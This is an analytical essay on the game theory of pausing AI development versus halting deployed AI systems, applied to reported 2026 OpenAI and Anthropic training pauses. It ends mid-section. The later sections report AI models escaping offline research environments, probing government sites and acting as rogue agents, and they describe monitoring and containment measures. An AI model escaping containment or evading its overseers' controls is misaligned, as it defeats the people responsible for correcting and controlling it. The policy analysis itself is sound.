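*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post from late 2023, observes that a shutdown would harm many identifiable people, including the developer's shareholders, employees and customers. For everyone else, it would reduce the risk of an unknown disaster by an unknown amount.

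The post draws a parallel with OpenAI's board, which had just fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. His departure threatened the multimillion-dollar payouts that senior employees were about to receive from a share sale. One reader objected that people turned against the board only when it failed to give a good reason, and that a halt with a good reason would succeed. The parallel is loose because the board was removing a person, apparently over trust and control more than safety.

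Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with a little. Suppose that a halt would cost 1,000 companies $1 million each and give each of 300 million people extra safety worth $10. The total gain would be $3 billion and the total loss $1 billion, yet a company might well spend $100,000 fighting the halt, while few people would give up an afternoon to defend safety worth $10 to them. Each person would get the safety whether or not they helped secure it, so each does better by leaving the work to others.

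According to UC San Diego lecture notes on the subject, small groups are easier to organise, and a member with enough at stake may pay for the whole effort alone. The operator of the halted system could be such a member. A chatbot's ordinary users are a large group, each with little at stake, so on Olson's theory the organised opposition should come mainly from the operator and its biggest business customers.

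Uncertainty about who will gain is a further obstacle to halting a system. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that voters may reject a reform that most of them would support once it was in place. Suppose that halting an AI system would return some work to people, leaving 55 out of 100 voters better off by 3 units each and 45 worse off by 2. Only 40 voters know that they will gain. The other 60 include 15 who will gain and 45 who will lose, but none of them knows which group they are in, so each has an expected loss of 0.75 units. They vote against the halt and win by 60 to 40. If the halt went ahead anyway, 55 voters would want to keep it.

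After a system is halted for safety, people may still doubt that the halt was needed, because nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. The blog post's example is the space shuttle Challenger. If NASA had delayed its launch in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the danger was real.

### What people lose in a pause

A pause in AI development also harms people, but most of them will never know. A patient might have had a better treatment if a more capable model had sped up medical research, but neither the patient nor the doctor can say which treatment that would have been. A long delay to medical research could do more harm than a week without a chatbot, even though the chatbot's users would complain more.

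Loss aversion may widen the gap. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for people's tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In an experiment by Kahneman and two economists, people who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much money to part with it as other people would pay for one. Researchers still disagree about how large and how general the effect is. If it holds for AI, losing a model will bother users more than waiting for an equally useful improvement.

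The developer, its investors and its chip suppliers can estimate what a pause in development would cost them, and they are few enough to organise against it. Customers who have already made plans around a promised model may also experience its delay as a loss. Halting a running system would provoke opposition from the same kinds of companies, and it would also take away something that every current user already has.

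### Shallow dependence and dangerous dependence

People can use a system heavily without depending on it much. Someone who drafts letters with one chatbot can easily switch to a competitor's. Such users lose little if their chatbot is halted, however many of them there are.

Users who can easily switch to a competitor's chatbot lose less when a system is halted, but the operator loses those customers. Switching also depends on the competitor continuing to run. If the United States and China agreed to halt every model above a certain level of capability, the competitor's chatbot might stop too. When a single company halts its system, easy switching reduces the safety gained as well as the disruption, because users may move their work to a system that is just as dangerous.

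Another reply is that dependence on a flawed system makes stopping it more important. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hazard in itself when people's well-being depends on a system that humanity no longer controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that if essential institutions rely on the same models, their failures may be correlated.

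Whether this favours a halt depends on how fast the potential harm grows compared with the cost of stopping. Suppose that a halt would cost C. If the system keeps running, there is a probability q that it fails, which costs C anyway because the service is lost, plus further damage H. A halt is the better choice if C < q(C + H), which means that

H / C > (1 − q) / q.

At a 10% chance of failure, a halt is justified only if the further damage it would prevent (H) is more than nine times the loss from halting (C). If growing dependence raises H and C in the same proportion, it doesn't change the decision. It strengthens the case for a halt if H grows faster, as it might if people gave the system control of power grids or weapons. It weakens the case if C grows faster, for instance because hospitals discard their old procedures without giving the system new powers.

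The formula counts harm to everybody, but an operator that bears most of C and only a small share of H may keep a system running when halting it would be better for society.

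## How the cost of stopping changes the game

A halt usually costs more than a pause at first. Whether the extra cost changes the game depends on how much safety stopping would bring and how much a rival could gain from it. The small model below can show where the game changes. It is new and much simpler than the published models, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### Five quantities and four payoffs

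Two rivals, A and B, again choose once between stopping and continuing. Both weigh the same five quantities:

- c, the stopping cost, is lost services and revenue in a halt and forgone improvement in a pause, whatever the rival does.
- g, the rival's gain, is what a side gains by continuing when its rival has stopped.
- l, the lone stopper's loss, is the extra loss to a side that stops while its rival continues.
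- b1, the first-stop benefit, is the value to each side of the fall in shared risk when one of them stops.
- b2, the second-stop benefit, is the value to each side of the further fall when the other stops as well.

Set the payoff when both continue at zero, so that P = 0. The other three payoffs are then:

- R = b1 + b2 − c, because both sides get the whole fall in risk and each bears its own stopping cost
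- T = b1 + g, because the side that continues is safer thanks to its rival's stop and also gains at its rival's expense
- S = b1 − c − l, because the side that stops alone gets only the first fall in risk and bears both kinds of loss

If B stops, A should stop too as long as R is above T, which means c is below b2 − g. If B continues, A should continue as long as P is above S, which means c is above b1 − l. Both sides prefer a joint stop to a joint race as long as R is above P, which means c is below b1 + b2.

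Suppose that c is above b1 − l, so that neither side would stop alone. The game then depends on c as follows:

| Stopping cost | Game | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below b2 − g | Assurance game | R > T > P > S |
| From b2 − g up to b1 + b2 | Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S |
| Above b1 + b2 | Deadlock | T > P > R > S |

Oye observed that changing the value of the outcomes can turn one game into another. He credited Jervis with showing how a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when joint restraint becomes more rewarding than exploiting a rival. Dependence shifts the payoffs in the opposite direction, making joint restraint less rewarding relative to exploiting a rival.

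If c is below b1 − l, a side would stop even if its rival continued. The game is then harmony if c is also below b2 − g, and chicken if c is above b2 − g. Chicken is therefore possible only when b1 − l is larger than b2 − g, which usually means that the first stop removes more of the danger than the second.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give an example that fits the formulas. They study goods such as disease control, which benefit other countries as well as the one that pays. In one of their games, a contribution costs 2, the first contribution is worth 3 to each country, and the second adds 1. If the rival's gain and the lone stopper's loss are both zero, then b1 = 3, b2 = 1 and c = 2 give the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0. Each country wants the other to pay, but would pay alone if the other didn't. Something similar could happen with two AI trading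 systems that are dangerous only because they react to each other. Switching off either one would remove the danger, and each owner would prefer that the other's system be switched off.

### The same rivals at three stopping costs

If b1 = 2, b2 = 8, g = 3 and l = 3, the two sides are in an assurance game up to a stopping cost of 5, and in a prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 10. Neither side would stop alone at any stopping cost, because b1 − l is negative.

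A pause might cost 1, because users keep everything they have. The result is an assurance game:

| Pause, c = 1 | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 9, 9 | −2, 5 |
| A continues | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

A halt might cost 7. If B stops, A now gets 5 by continuing and only 3 by stopping, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| Halt, c = 7 | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −8, 5 |
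| A continues | 5, −8 | 0, 0 |

With still deeper dependence, a halt might cost 12. Both sides would then rather live with the danger than switch off together, and the game is a deadlock:

| Halt, c = 12 | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −13, 5 |
| A continues | 5, −13 | 0, 0 |

Dependence also does harm before it changes the type of game, because it raises the confidence A needs in B. With these numbers, the earlier formula for that confidence reduces to (c + 1) / 6, so A needs to be 33% confident when the stopping cost c is 1, 67% when it is 3, and 92% when it is 4.5.

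### The prisoner's dilemma is a window

As the cost of stopping rises, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and then deadlock. The prisoner's dilemma covers a range of stopping costs of width b1 + g. This width equals T − P, which is what a side that continues gains if its rival stops. In the example, the range is 5 units wide. If dependence keeps growing, rivals pass through the dilemma into deadlock.

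Inside the window, an agreement to halt is worth having but needs enforcement. At a stopping cost of 7, a fine of a little more than 2 on any side that continues alone would bring T below R and restore the assurance game. At a cost of 12, a fine of more than 7 would make breaking a joint halt unprofitable, but neither side would agree to the fine because both would be 2 units worse off under the halt than if both had continued.

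The window also closes completely for a weakest-link risk, which stays as high as before if even one side continues, because b1 is then zero. Arce and Sandler repeat the standard example of a dike around a circular island, where everyone's safety depends on the lowest stretch. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour, so the islanders face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

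If the side that continues also gains nothing at its rival's expense, g is zero too and T equals P. Two countries that each use AI to run their own power grid might be in this position, since neither grid works better when the other country switches its system off. In this case, growing dependence changes the game directly from an assurance game to deadlock, at the point where c equals b2. Dependence can create a prisoner's dilemma only if a side can gain by continuing when its rival stops.

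The benefit of stopping depends partly on the kind of danger. If each system independently has a probability q of causing a disaster, and a disaster would mean a loss of D for each side, then stopping the first system is worth b1 = q(1 − q)D to each side and stopping the second is worth b2 = qD. At q = 10% and D = 100, b1 is 9 and b2 is 10. With g and l still at 3, the assurance game now exists only for stopping costs between 6 and 7. Below 6 the game is harmony, and from 7 to 19 it is a prisoner's dilemma.

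Misuse is different because a criminal who wants help writing malicious software can use whichever system is still running, so the first stop achieves very little. With b1 = 0 and b2 = 10, the game is an assurance game at every cost up to 7 and a prisoner's dilemma only from 7 to 10. The worked example (b1 = 2, b2 = 8) is closer to misuse than to independent accidents. If independent accidents are the main worry, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely over a wide range of costs, though at low costs each side would stop without any agreement.

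### Which danger a stop removes

So far only c has changed between the pause and the halt. In practice, the harm prevented also differs, since a pause prevents harm that the next system might do and a halt prevents harm from the present one.

The case for a halt is weaker if each new model is more dangerous than the last. Suppose today's system is a quarter as dangerous as its successor, so that halting it has a b1 of 0.5 and a b2 of 2. If stopping costs 7, the game is a deadlock, although a pause that cost 1 and prevented the larger danger would still produce an assurance game. A developer that halted its product without pausing development could even use the freed chips to speed up its next training run.

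In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), disaster comes from developing a technology, not from using it, so firms that stop developing remove all future risk and keep earning from what they have built. A halt would be pointless in this model because b1 and b2 would both be zero, and any stopping cost would produce a deadlock. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published two months later, existing capabilities stay dangerous during a pause. A halt makes most sense if that assumption is right and the system in service is already more capable than safety measures can handle.

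### Customers who leave

A rival pulls ahead gradually during a pause in development, but when a running system is halted, the rival can start taking its customers the same day. Consumers, at least, can switch chatbots very quickly. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, 2026, as on the day before. They were objecting to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. By Monday, Claude had passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

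These people left a service that was still working, so users of a halted one would have a stronger reason to leave. But the figures are for phone apps, which take seconds to remove, whereas a bank that has built a model into its software could not switch to another over a weekend.

In the model, easy switching lowers the users' share of c and raises g and l for the companies. Suppose c is only 2, but g and l are both 7. Then R is 8 and T is 9, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma even though hardly anyone depends on either of them. Two companies selling interchangeable chatbots could be in this position from launch.

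If two companies halt together, neither loses customers to the other, but both would lose customers to a third company that stayed outside the agreement. Each would suffer this loss whatever the other does, so it belongs in c. Leaving a capable competitor out of the agreement therefore makes halting more expensive for every company in it.

### When one side depends more than the other

Rivals may not depend on their systems equally, and one dependent side is enough to prevent a joint halt. Suppose halting lowers A's payoff by 7 and B's by only 1, with everything else as in the worked example. B would stop if A did, but A would continue whatever B did. B can work this out, so both continue and get nothing, although a joint halt would have given A 3 and B 9.

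B could pay A to join. If A receives 3 for halting, each side gets 6 from the joint halt, more than the 5 it would get by continuing alone. Any payment between 2 and 4 would work. If a halt cost A 12, however, A would want more than 7, and B would do better to keep its own system running while A stopped than to stop too and pay more than 4. The deal could still leave both better off than racing, but someone would have to enforce it.

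In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when rivals differ in capability, under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A halt may reverse these roles, because the side with the best system will often have the most customers and the most institutions that depend on it. The leader may therefore be more willing than the laggard to pause development but less willing to switch off its system. The laggard has fewer users and would lose less from a joint halt, so it could easily offer one, and the leader might reasonably suspect that the offer was meant to remove its advantage.

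### A halt is easy to see and easy to reverse

In one respect, rivals should find it easier to agree on a halt than on a pause. Outsiders may not learn about training inside a data centre until a new model appears, while anybody with an account can check within minutes whether a public service is responding. A halt also leaves the model's file intact, so a side that sees its rival restart can switch its own system back on, as long as it has kept the chips and staff ready.

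Quick responses to cheating can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals agree to a 30-day halt, a halt costs 7, and each side earns the payoffs in the second matrix every day. A side that keeps the agreement gets 3 a day, or 90 in total. A side that restarts on the first day gets 5 a day until its rival responds, and nothing after that. It earns more than 90 only if the rival takes more than 18 days to respond. If the rival responds after one day, it earns only 5.

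Either side could still wait to cheat until the last day, when the other has no time to respond. In strict theory this ruins the whole agreement, because each side expects the other to cheat on day 30 and so cheats on day 29, and so on back to the first day. But a well-timed breach can add at most 2, which is very little compared with 90, and people do not seem to reason all the way back.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with students who played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas for money against a series of anonymous partners. Students either made a single choice for the whole minute, chose again in each of eight equal turns, or could switch at any moment and immediately see the other player's choice. After some practice, pairs spent none of their time cooperating when they chose once, about 30% when they had eight turns, and almost 80% when they could switch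 freely. The median in the free version was about 90% for most of the payoffs tested.

In further sessions, they varied the number of turns and found that cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the turns got shorter. With one-second turns, it was close to the level in the free version. Their explanation draws on the economist Roy Radner's idea that a player loses a lot by ending cooperation much too early but can never lose much by holding on until nearly the end.

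One second of a one-minute game corresponds to half a day of a 30-day halt. Customers would notice a restarted public service sooner than that, and another developer might well respond in time, but a new training run could stay hidden for months. However, the students were playing for a few cents a point and had no shareholders or angry customers. They could also reverse a choice by pressing one key, whereas an operator that restarts may have lost some of its users.

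Outsiders also can't always tell whether a system has been halted. A company could close its app but keep running the model for its own researchers, and a government could end public access to a system but let the army keep using it. Breaching a halt restores the danger immediately, whereas a developer that breaches a pause still needs time to build a dangerous new system.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delays are long, it can be an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. If they are short, both eventually stop, but each prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm doubt whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can then make matters worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other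 to stop. Stopping is permanent in their model, which makes going first more dangerous than it would be in a halt. Even so, rivals planning a joint halt would be wise to agree to switch off at the same minute.

Each side of a conditional agreement must be able to detect a breach. Oye holds that it must also have enough control over its own organisations to respond in kind, and gives the example of arms suppliers and defence planners who resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation is a response to a rival. Hospitals and businesses that depend on an AI system could similarly resist halting it. They would welcome a restart but oppose the next halt, so an agreement that broke down once might be hard to re-establish.

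### What a warning can do

If both sides double their estimate of the danger after a serious accident or a convincing test result, b1 rises to 4 and b2 to 16 in the worked example. The assurance game then extends to a stopping cost of 13, and deadlock begins only at 20. A halt with a stopping cost of 7 is an assurance game again, and each side needs to be only 50% confident in the other. The halt with a stopping cost of 12 also becomes an assurance game, but it requires 92% confidence.

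The rise in b2 is what matters here. A side whose rival has already stopped keeps b1 whatever it does next, so its choice depends only on the danger from its own system. If a halt costs 7, a warning that raised b1 from 2 to 11 but left b2 at 8 would change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken.

A vague warning may have no effect, as *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains for global warming. If everybody knows exactly where catastrophe begins, a large emitter can see that its own restraint will avert it once enough others hold back, so it has reason to join them. If nobody knows, each emitter's restraint only slightly lowers the odds of catastrophe, and emitters are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

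The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to reach a target, and every member lost €15 if the group fell short. When the target was exactly 150 chips, 80% of the groups reached it. That fell to 40% when the target could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and to zero when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning could help a group recover from a bad start. In the experiment, 240 people played in groups of six, and each person began with $40. Over ten rounds, the members paid into a common fund, and if the fund ended below a target, they lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew from the start that the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between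 $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average total paid in | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Target exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | $109.40 | 40% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | $124.20 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the vague one did not. With only ten groups of each kind, though, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed success, although that was just $22 each. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning can prompt action but may need to be combined with other measures.

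A warning about AI would restore an assurance game only if it were similarly precise. If both sides had evidence that a particular model can escape its operators' control, and that the rival's model has the same flaw, each would know what its own stop would achieve. If they were told only that AI is becoming more dangerous, each could still think that its own system is not the problem.

### How the costs change with time

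A single number for c leaves out how the costs of a pause and a halt build up over time. If AI improves by one unit a month, a developer that has paused for t months is running a system t units behind the one it would have had, and its losses add up to t²/2. The monthly loss from a halt may instead shrink as users find substitutes. If it starts at 10 units, and about 39% of the users who still lack a substitute find one each month, the total loss after t months is 20(1 − e^(−0.5t)), which never exceeds 20.

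| Months stopped | Total cost of pause | Total cost of halt | Monthly cost of pause by then | Monthly cost of halt by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 72 | 20 | 12 | Almost 0 |

Nobody has measured these curves, and only their shapes matter here. In them, pausing development costs much less at first than halting a running system. The cumulative costs are equal after a little more than six months, and after a year the pause has cost over three times as much as the halt.

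The worked example can also be treated as a monthly choice, in which each month of a joint stop brings the same b1 of 2 and b2 of 8, and each side decides again whether to stay stopped. An agreement to pause should then be easy to start but increasingly hard to keep, because the pause is an assurance game for the first five months, a prisoner's dilemma for the next five, and a deadlock after that. An agreement to halt should be hard to start but become easier to keep, because the halt starts at the edge of deadlock, is a prisoner's dilemma for about six weeks, and is an assurance game from then on.

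The game therefore also depends on how far ahead each side looks. Over a year, a joint halt would bring each side safety worth 120 and losses of 20, for a net gain of 100, while continuing alone would bring 60. This makes the halt an assurance game over a year, even though it is a prisoner's dilemma over its first month.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had a similar structure. Each round on its own was a deadlock, because two unsafe players earned 2 points each and two safe players earned 1 each. Joint safety became better only when the risk was high enough and the players considered its effect on them over the whole race. A government that worries about next week's complaints will find less reason to halt a system than one that plans for the next year.

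All this assumes that users can find substitutes. If a joint halt covers every comparable model, they may find none. The monthly cost could then stay near 10 for a long time, which would keep the halt close to deadlock.

### Two objections

Pausing may already be a prisoner's dilemma, even without dependence, if a side that continued alone could gain a decisive lead. If g rises from 3 to 7.5 in the worked example, the assurance game ends at a stopping cost of 0.5, so even the pause that costs 1 is a prisoner's dilemma.

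There is some evidence against this for companies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, these answers mean that both men rank R above T. But an executive gives up nothing by saying so while no such agreement is on offer.

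*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives theoretical support for the objection. In its model of a race to be first, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so that harm cancels out when a player decides whether to move. This reasoning fits a race that somebody is bound to finish. It doesn't settle the choice when both rivals can stop, because the danger remains if one side continues alone but disappears if both stop.

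Dependence matters even if the objection is right and both cases are the same type of game. With g at 7.5, a fine of just over 0.5 would be enough to sustain the pause, but a halt that costs 7 would need a fine of more than 6.5. The joint halt would also be worth only 3 to each side, compared with 9 for the joint pause, so both sides would have less reason to pay for inspectors and enforcement.

The other objection concerns what belongs in c. A company may have spent billions on a data centre, but it can't get that money back by keeping a dangerous model running. Economists call such spending a sunk cost and rightly advise leaving it out of the decision. c should contain only what a side would lose from now on, which includes the income the data centre would have earned next year but not its price. A hospital's decision to dismiss its record-keepers is also in the past, but if the AI system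 stops tomorrow, the hospital will be short of record-keepers tomorrow, and c should include all of that loss.

People often find it hard to ignore sunk costs. Suppose that a developer has spent 5 units on a system and would lose 7 more by halting it. The true stopping cost is 7, and the developer and its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma that an enforceable agreement could solve. A chief executive who adds the 5 already spent will put the cost at 12, mistake the game for a deadlock, and turn down a joint halt that would have left the company 3 units better off.

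## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In the model, a side stops without its rival only if the safety it gains outweighs both its stopping cost and the ground it loses to its rival. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after its models reached the internet from a research environment designed to keep them offline. It did not make either pause conditional on what its competitors did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

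### What stopped and what continued

In the first pause, which it disclosed on August 18, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the large one would be safe. OpenAI said many training and testing jobs involving Astra, its next model, would stay paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Research on safety and on making models behave as intended would move first. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company also disabled an internal prototype involved in the July incident. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so disabling it did not affect customers.

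Customers did have to wait for Astra, but not for long. In early August, OpenAI slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra by early September.

OpenAI announced the second, broader pause on Friday, September 25. It covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference (for example, runs that can execute code) on the company's newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the service that outside developers build on ran as usual, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI held its annual developer conference on September 29, during the pause.

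Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1, which was six days after the announcement. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on September 20, the day of the incident.

The second pause was also partly a halt. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced models along with training, so its own staff had lost access to working systems. They presumably used the released models instead, which would have kept the disruption small. OpenAI's customers lost nothing comparable to the models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June.

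Halting the models OpenAI uses internally could become more disruptive. In August, the company wrote that it expected models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". During the second pause, it was already using teams of AI agents to test its defences. If the engineers who repair a lab's security come to depend on its newest models, switching those models off will slow the repairs.

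### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't put a number on them. Its finances give a rough ceiling. A Chinese business reporter, 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relayed figures that foreign media had obtained from investors:

| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
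| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion |

OpenAI's revenue and loss for the second quarter add up to total costs of about $19 billion, or $2.9 billion every two weeks. Idling the whole company for two weeks would have cost roughly that much, but most of it kept working. If the suspended runs made up a tenth of OpenAI's spending and half of their chips were put to other use, the idle computing power cost about $150 million. Both shares are guesses. If the runs made up a fifth of spending and none of the chips were reused, the cost would be about $580 million, still less than 5% of the quarter's operating loss.

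OpenAI probably used some of the computing power for other work. It used a large amount to run AI agents that searched the training environments for weaknesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

The cost of delay is harder to see because it comes later. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI's revenue grew by $1 billion from one quarter to the next. At that rate, if the pause delayed every later release by two weeks and revenue growth was delayed equally, OpenAI would earn about $150 million less each quarter until it caught up. This probably overstates the loss, since some of the growth would have come from new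 customers for existing models.

The second pause also ended the training run in which the September incident happened. OpenAI decided to begin a new run, with more measures to keep the model on task, rather than restart the old one. Much of the computing power already used on the old run was presumably wasted.

OpenAI also added automated monitoring, which now covers all tool-using inference on Astra, as well as all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors. Over a year, that adds up to about ten weeks of computing for those workloads, five times the loss from a two-week stop, so the lasting safeguards may well be a greater burden on OpenAI than the pauses were.

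刘 reported that some shareholders were disappointed that summer because OpenAI was growing much more slowly than Anthropic, which had taken in more than $11.5 billion between April and June. The pauses don't seem to have been the reason for their disappointment. The April-to-June quarter ended before either pause began, so its figures can't be used to measure what a pause did to revenue. Share prices can't be used either, because both companies were still preparing to sell shares to the public.

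OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. In the model, keeping staff who would otherwise have left lowers the stopping cost.

### Whether rivals slowed down

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a report it had just published. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own that came to light in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

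If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was over by the start of September, it probably began before OpenAI announced anything. The dates therefore don't support reading the two pauses as a successful assurance game, in which one company stopped and the other followed. Each company had its own incidents to deal with. They may have been paused at the same time, but neither had told the public, so neither could have pointed to the other's pause as a reason for its own.

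Some people in the industry attributed both companies' decisions to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including these two, asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. A company has less to lose by slowing down when its own employees want it to, which fits Freedman's point about resignations. But the letter was a response to the incidents, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

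There is no sign that competitors won customers because of the pauses, and little reason to expect it, since ChatGPT worked normally throughout. The risk for OpenAI was losing customers later. Nolan described both companies as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would switch to a competitor's more capable model. A few weeks is too short a time to show whether customers would do so.

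The pauses didn't change the US government's position either. In the week of the second pause, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reported that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. A leader with those views will prefer continuing alone to a joint stop, even if some companies in the same country would prefer the joint stop.

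### A safety pause or a troubled training run

Training runs sometimes go badly for ordinary technical reasons, and a company might prefer to call the resulting delay a safety measure. 刘 quoted online commenters who wondered in August whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for disappointing runs, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a technical delay. Others dismissed the announcement as marketing, or asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could examine to check that the security work was complete.

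A suspended training run is equally harmless whether its owner stopped it over safety concerns or poor results. But the reason matters to a competitor considering joining a future pause. The competitor needs to know whether OpenAI would also stop when its training was going well, and a pause in which OpenAI gave up nothing would be poor evidence of that.

Suppose that a competitor considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the developer is cautious and pauses after every serious incident, or it isn't and announces a pause only if its training happens to be going badly, which is the case 40% of the time. After an incident and a pause, the competitor should put the chance that the developer is cautious at

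0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

If only a cautious developer would keep to a joint stop, this level of confidence just meets the 67% threshold in the worked example for a stop that lowers the payoff by 3. It falls short of the 92% threshold for a stop that lowers the payoff by 4.5. If outsiders could rule out a troubled training run as the reason for the pause, the pause would show that the developer is cautious.

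OpenAI's explanation for the first pause is believable. Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, commented on it publicly, and Anthropic paused after similar trouble. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that OpenAI had other reasons for putting its largest planned run on hold, without giving a date, and for abandoning a run in September. A company would scrap a run if the model kept escaping its environment or if the model was turning out to be mediocre.

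Outsiders also learned about most of these events late:

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | Two weeks, after the July incident | August 18 |
| Start of second pause | Between September 20 and 25 | September 25 |
| Training resumes | October 1 | October 23 |

If a competitor had stopped its own training in September on the understanding that OpenAI had stopped too, it could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. OpenAI had made no promise to anybody, so this was not cheating. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay can make an agreement to slow down collapse.

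The condition for restarting was also hard to check. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. It now runs its frontier training without internet access and will do so until it judges its safeguards sufficient. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a pause should last as long as a company needs to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed time. That makes sense for one company acting alone, but a competitor deciding whether to match the pause could rely more easily on a date than on OpenAI's confidence in its own work.

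In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October. Outside reviewers can therefore find problems that a company has missed, but they need continued access to confirm that the company has fixed them.

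OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If outsiders could read such documents, they would have some evidence of why a run had stopped and what had changed before it restarted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

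### Why OpenAI could afford to pause alone

OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else, even though pausing alone gave a lower payoff than continuing in the worked example. With the lone stopper's loss (l) set at 3, the payoffs were −2 for pausing alone and 0 for continuing.

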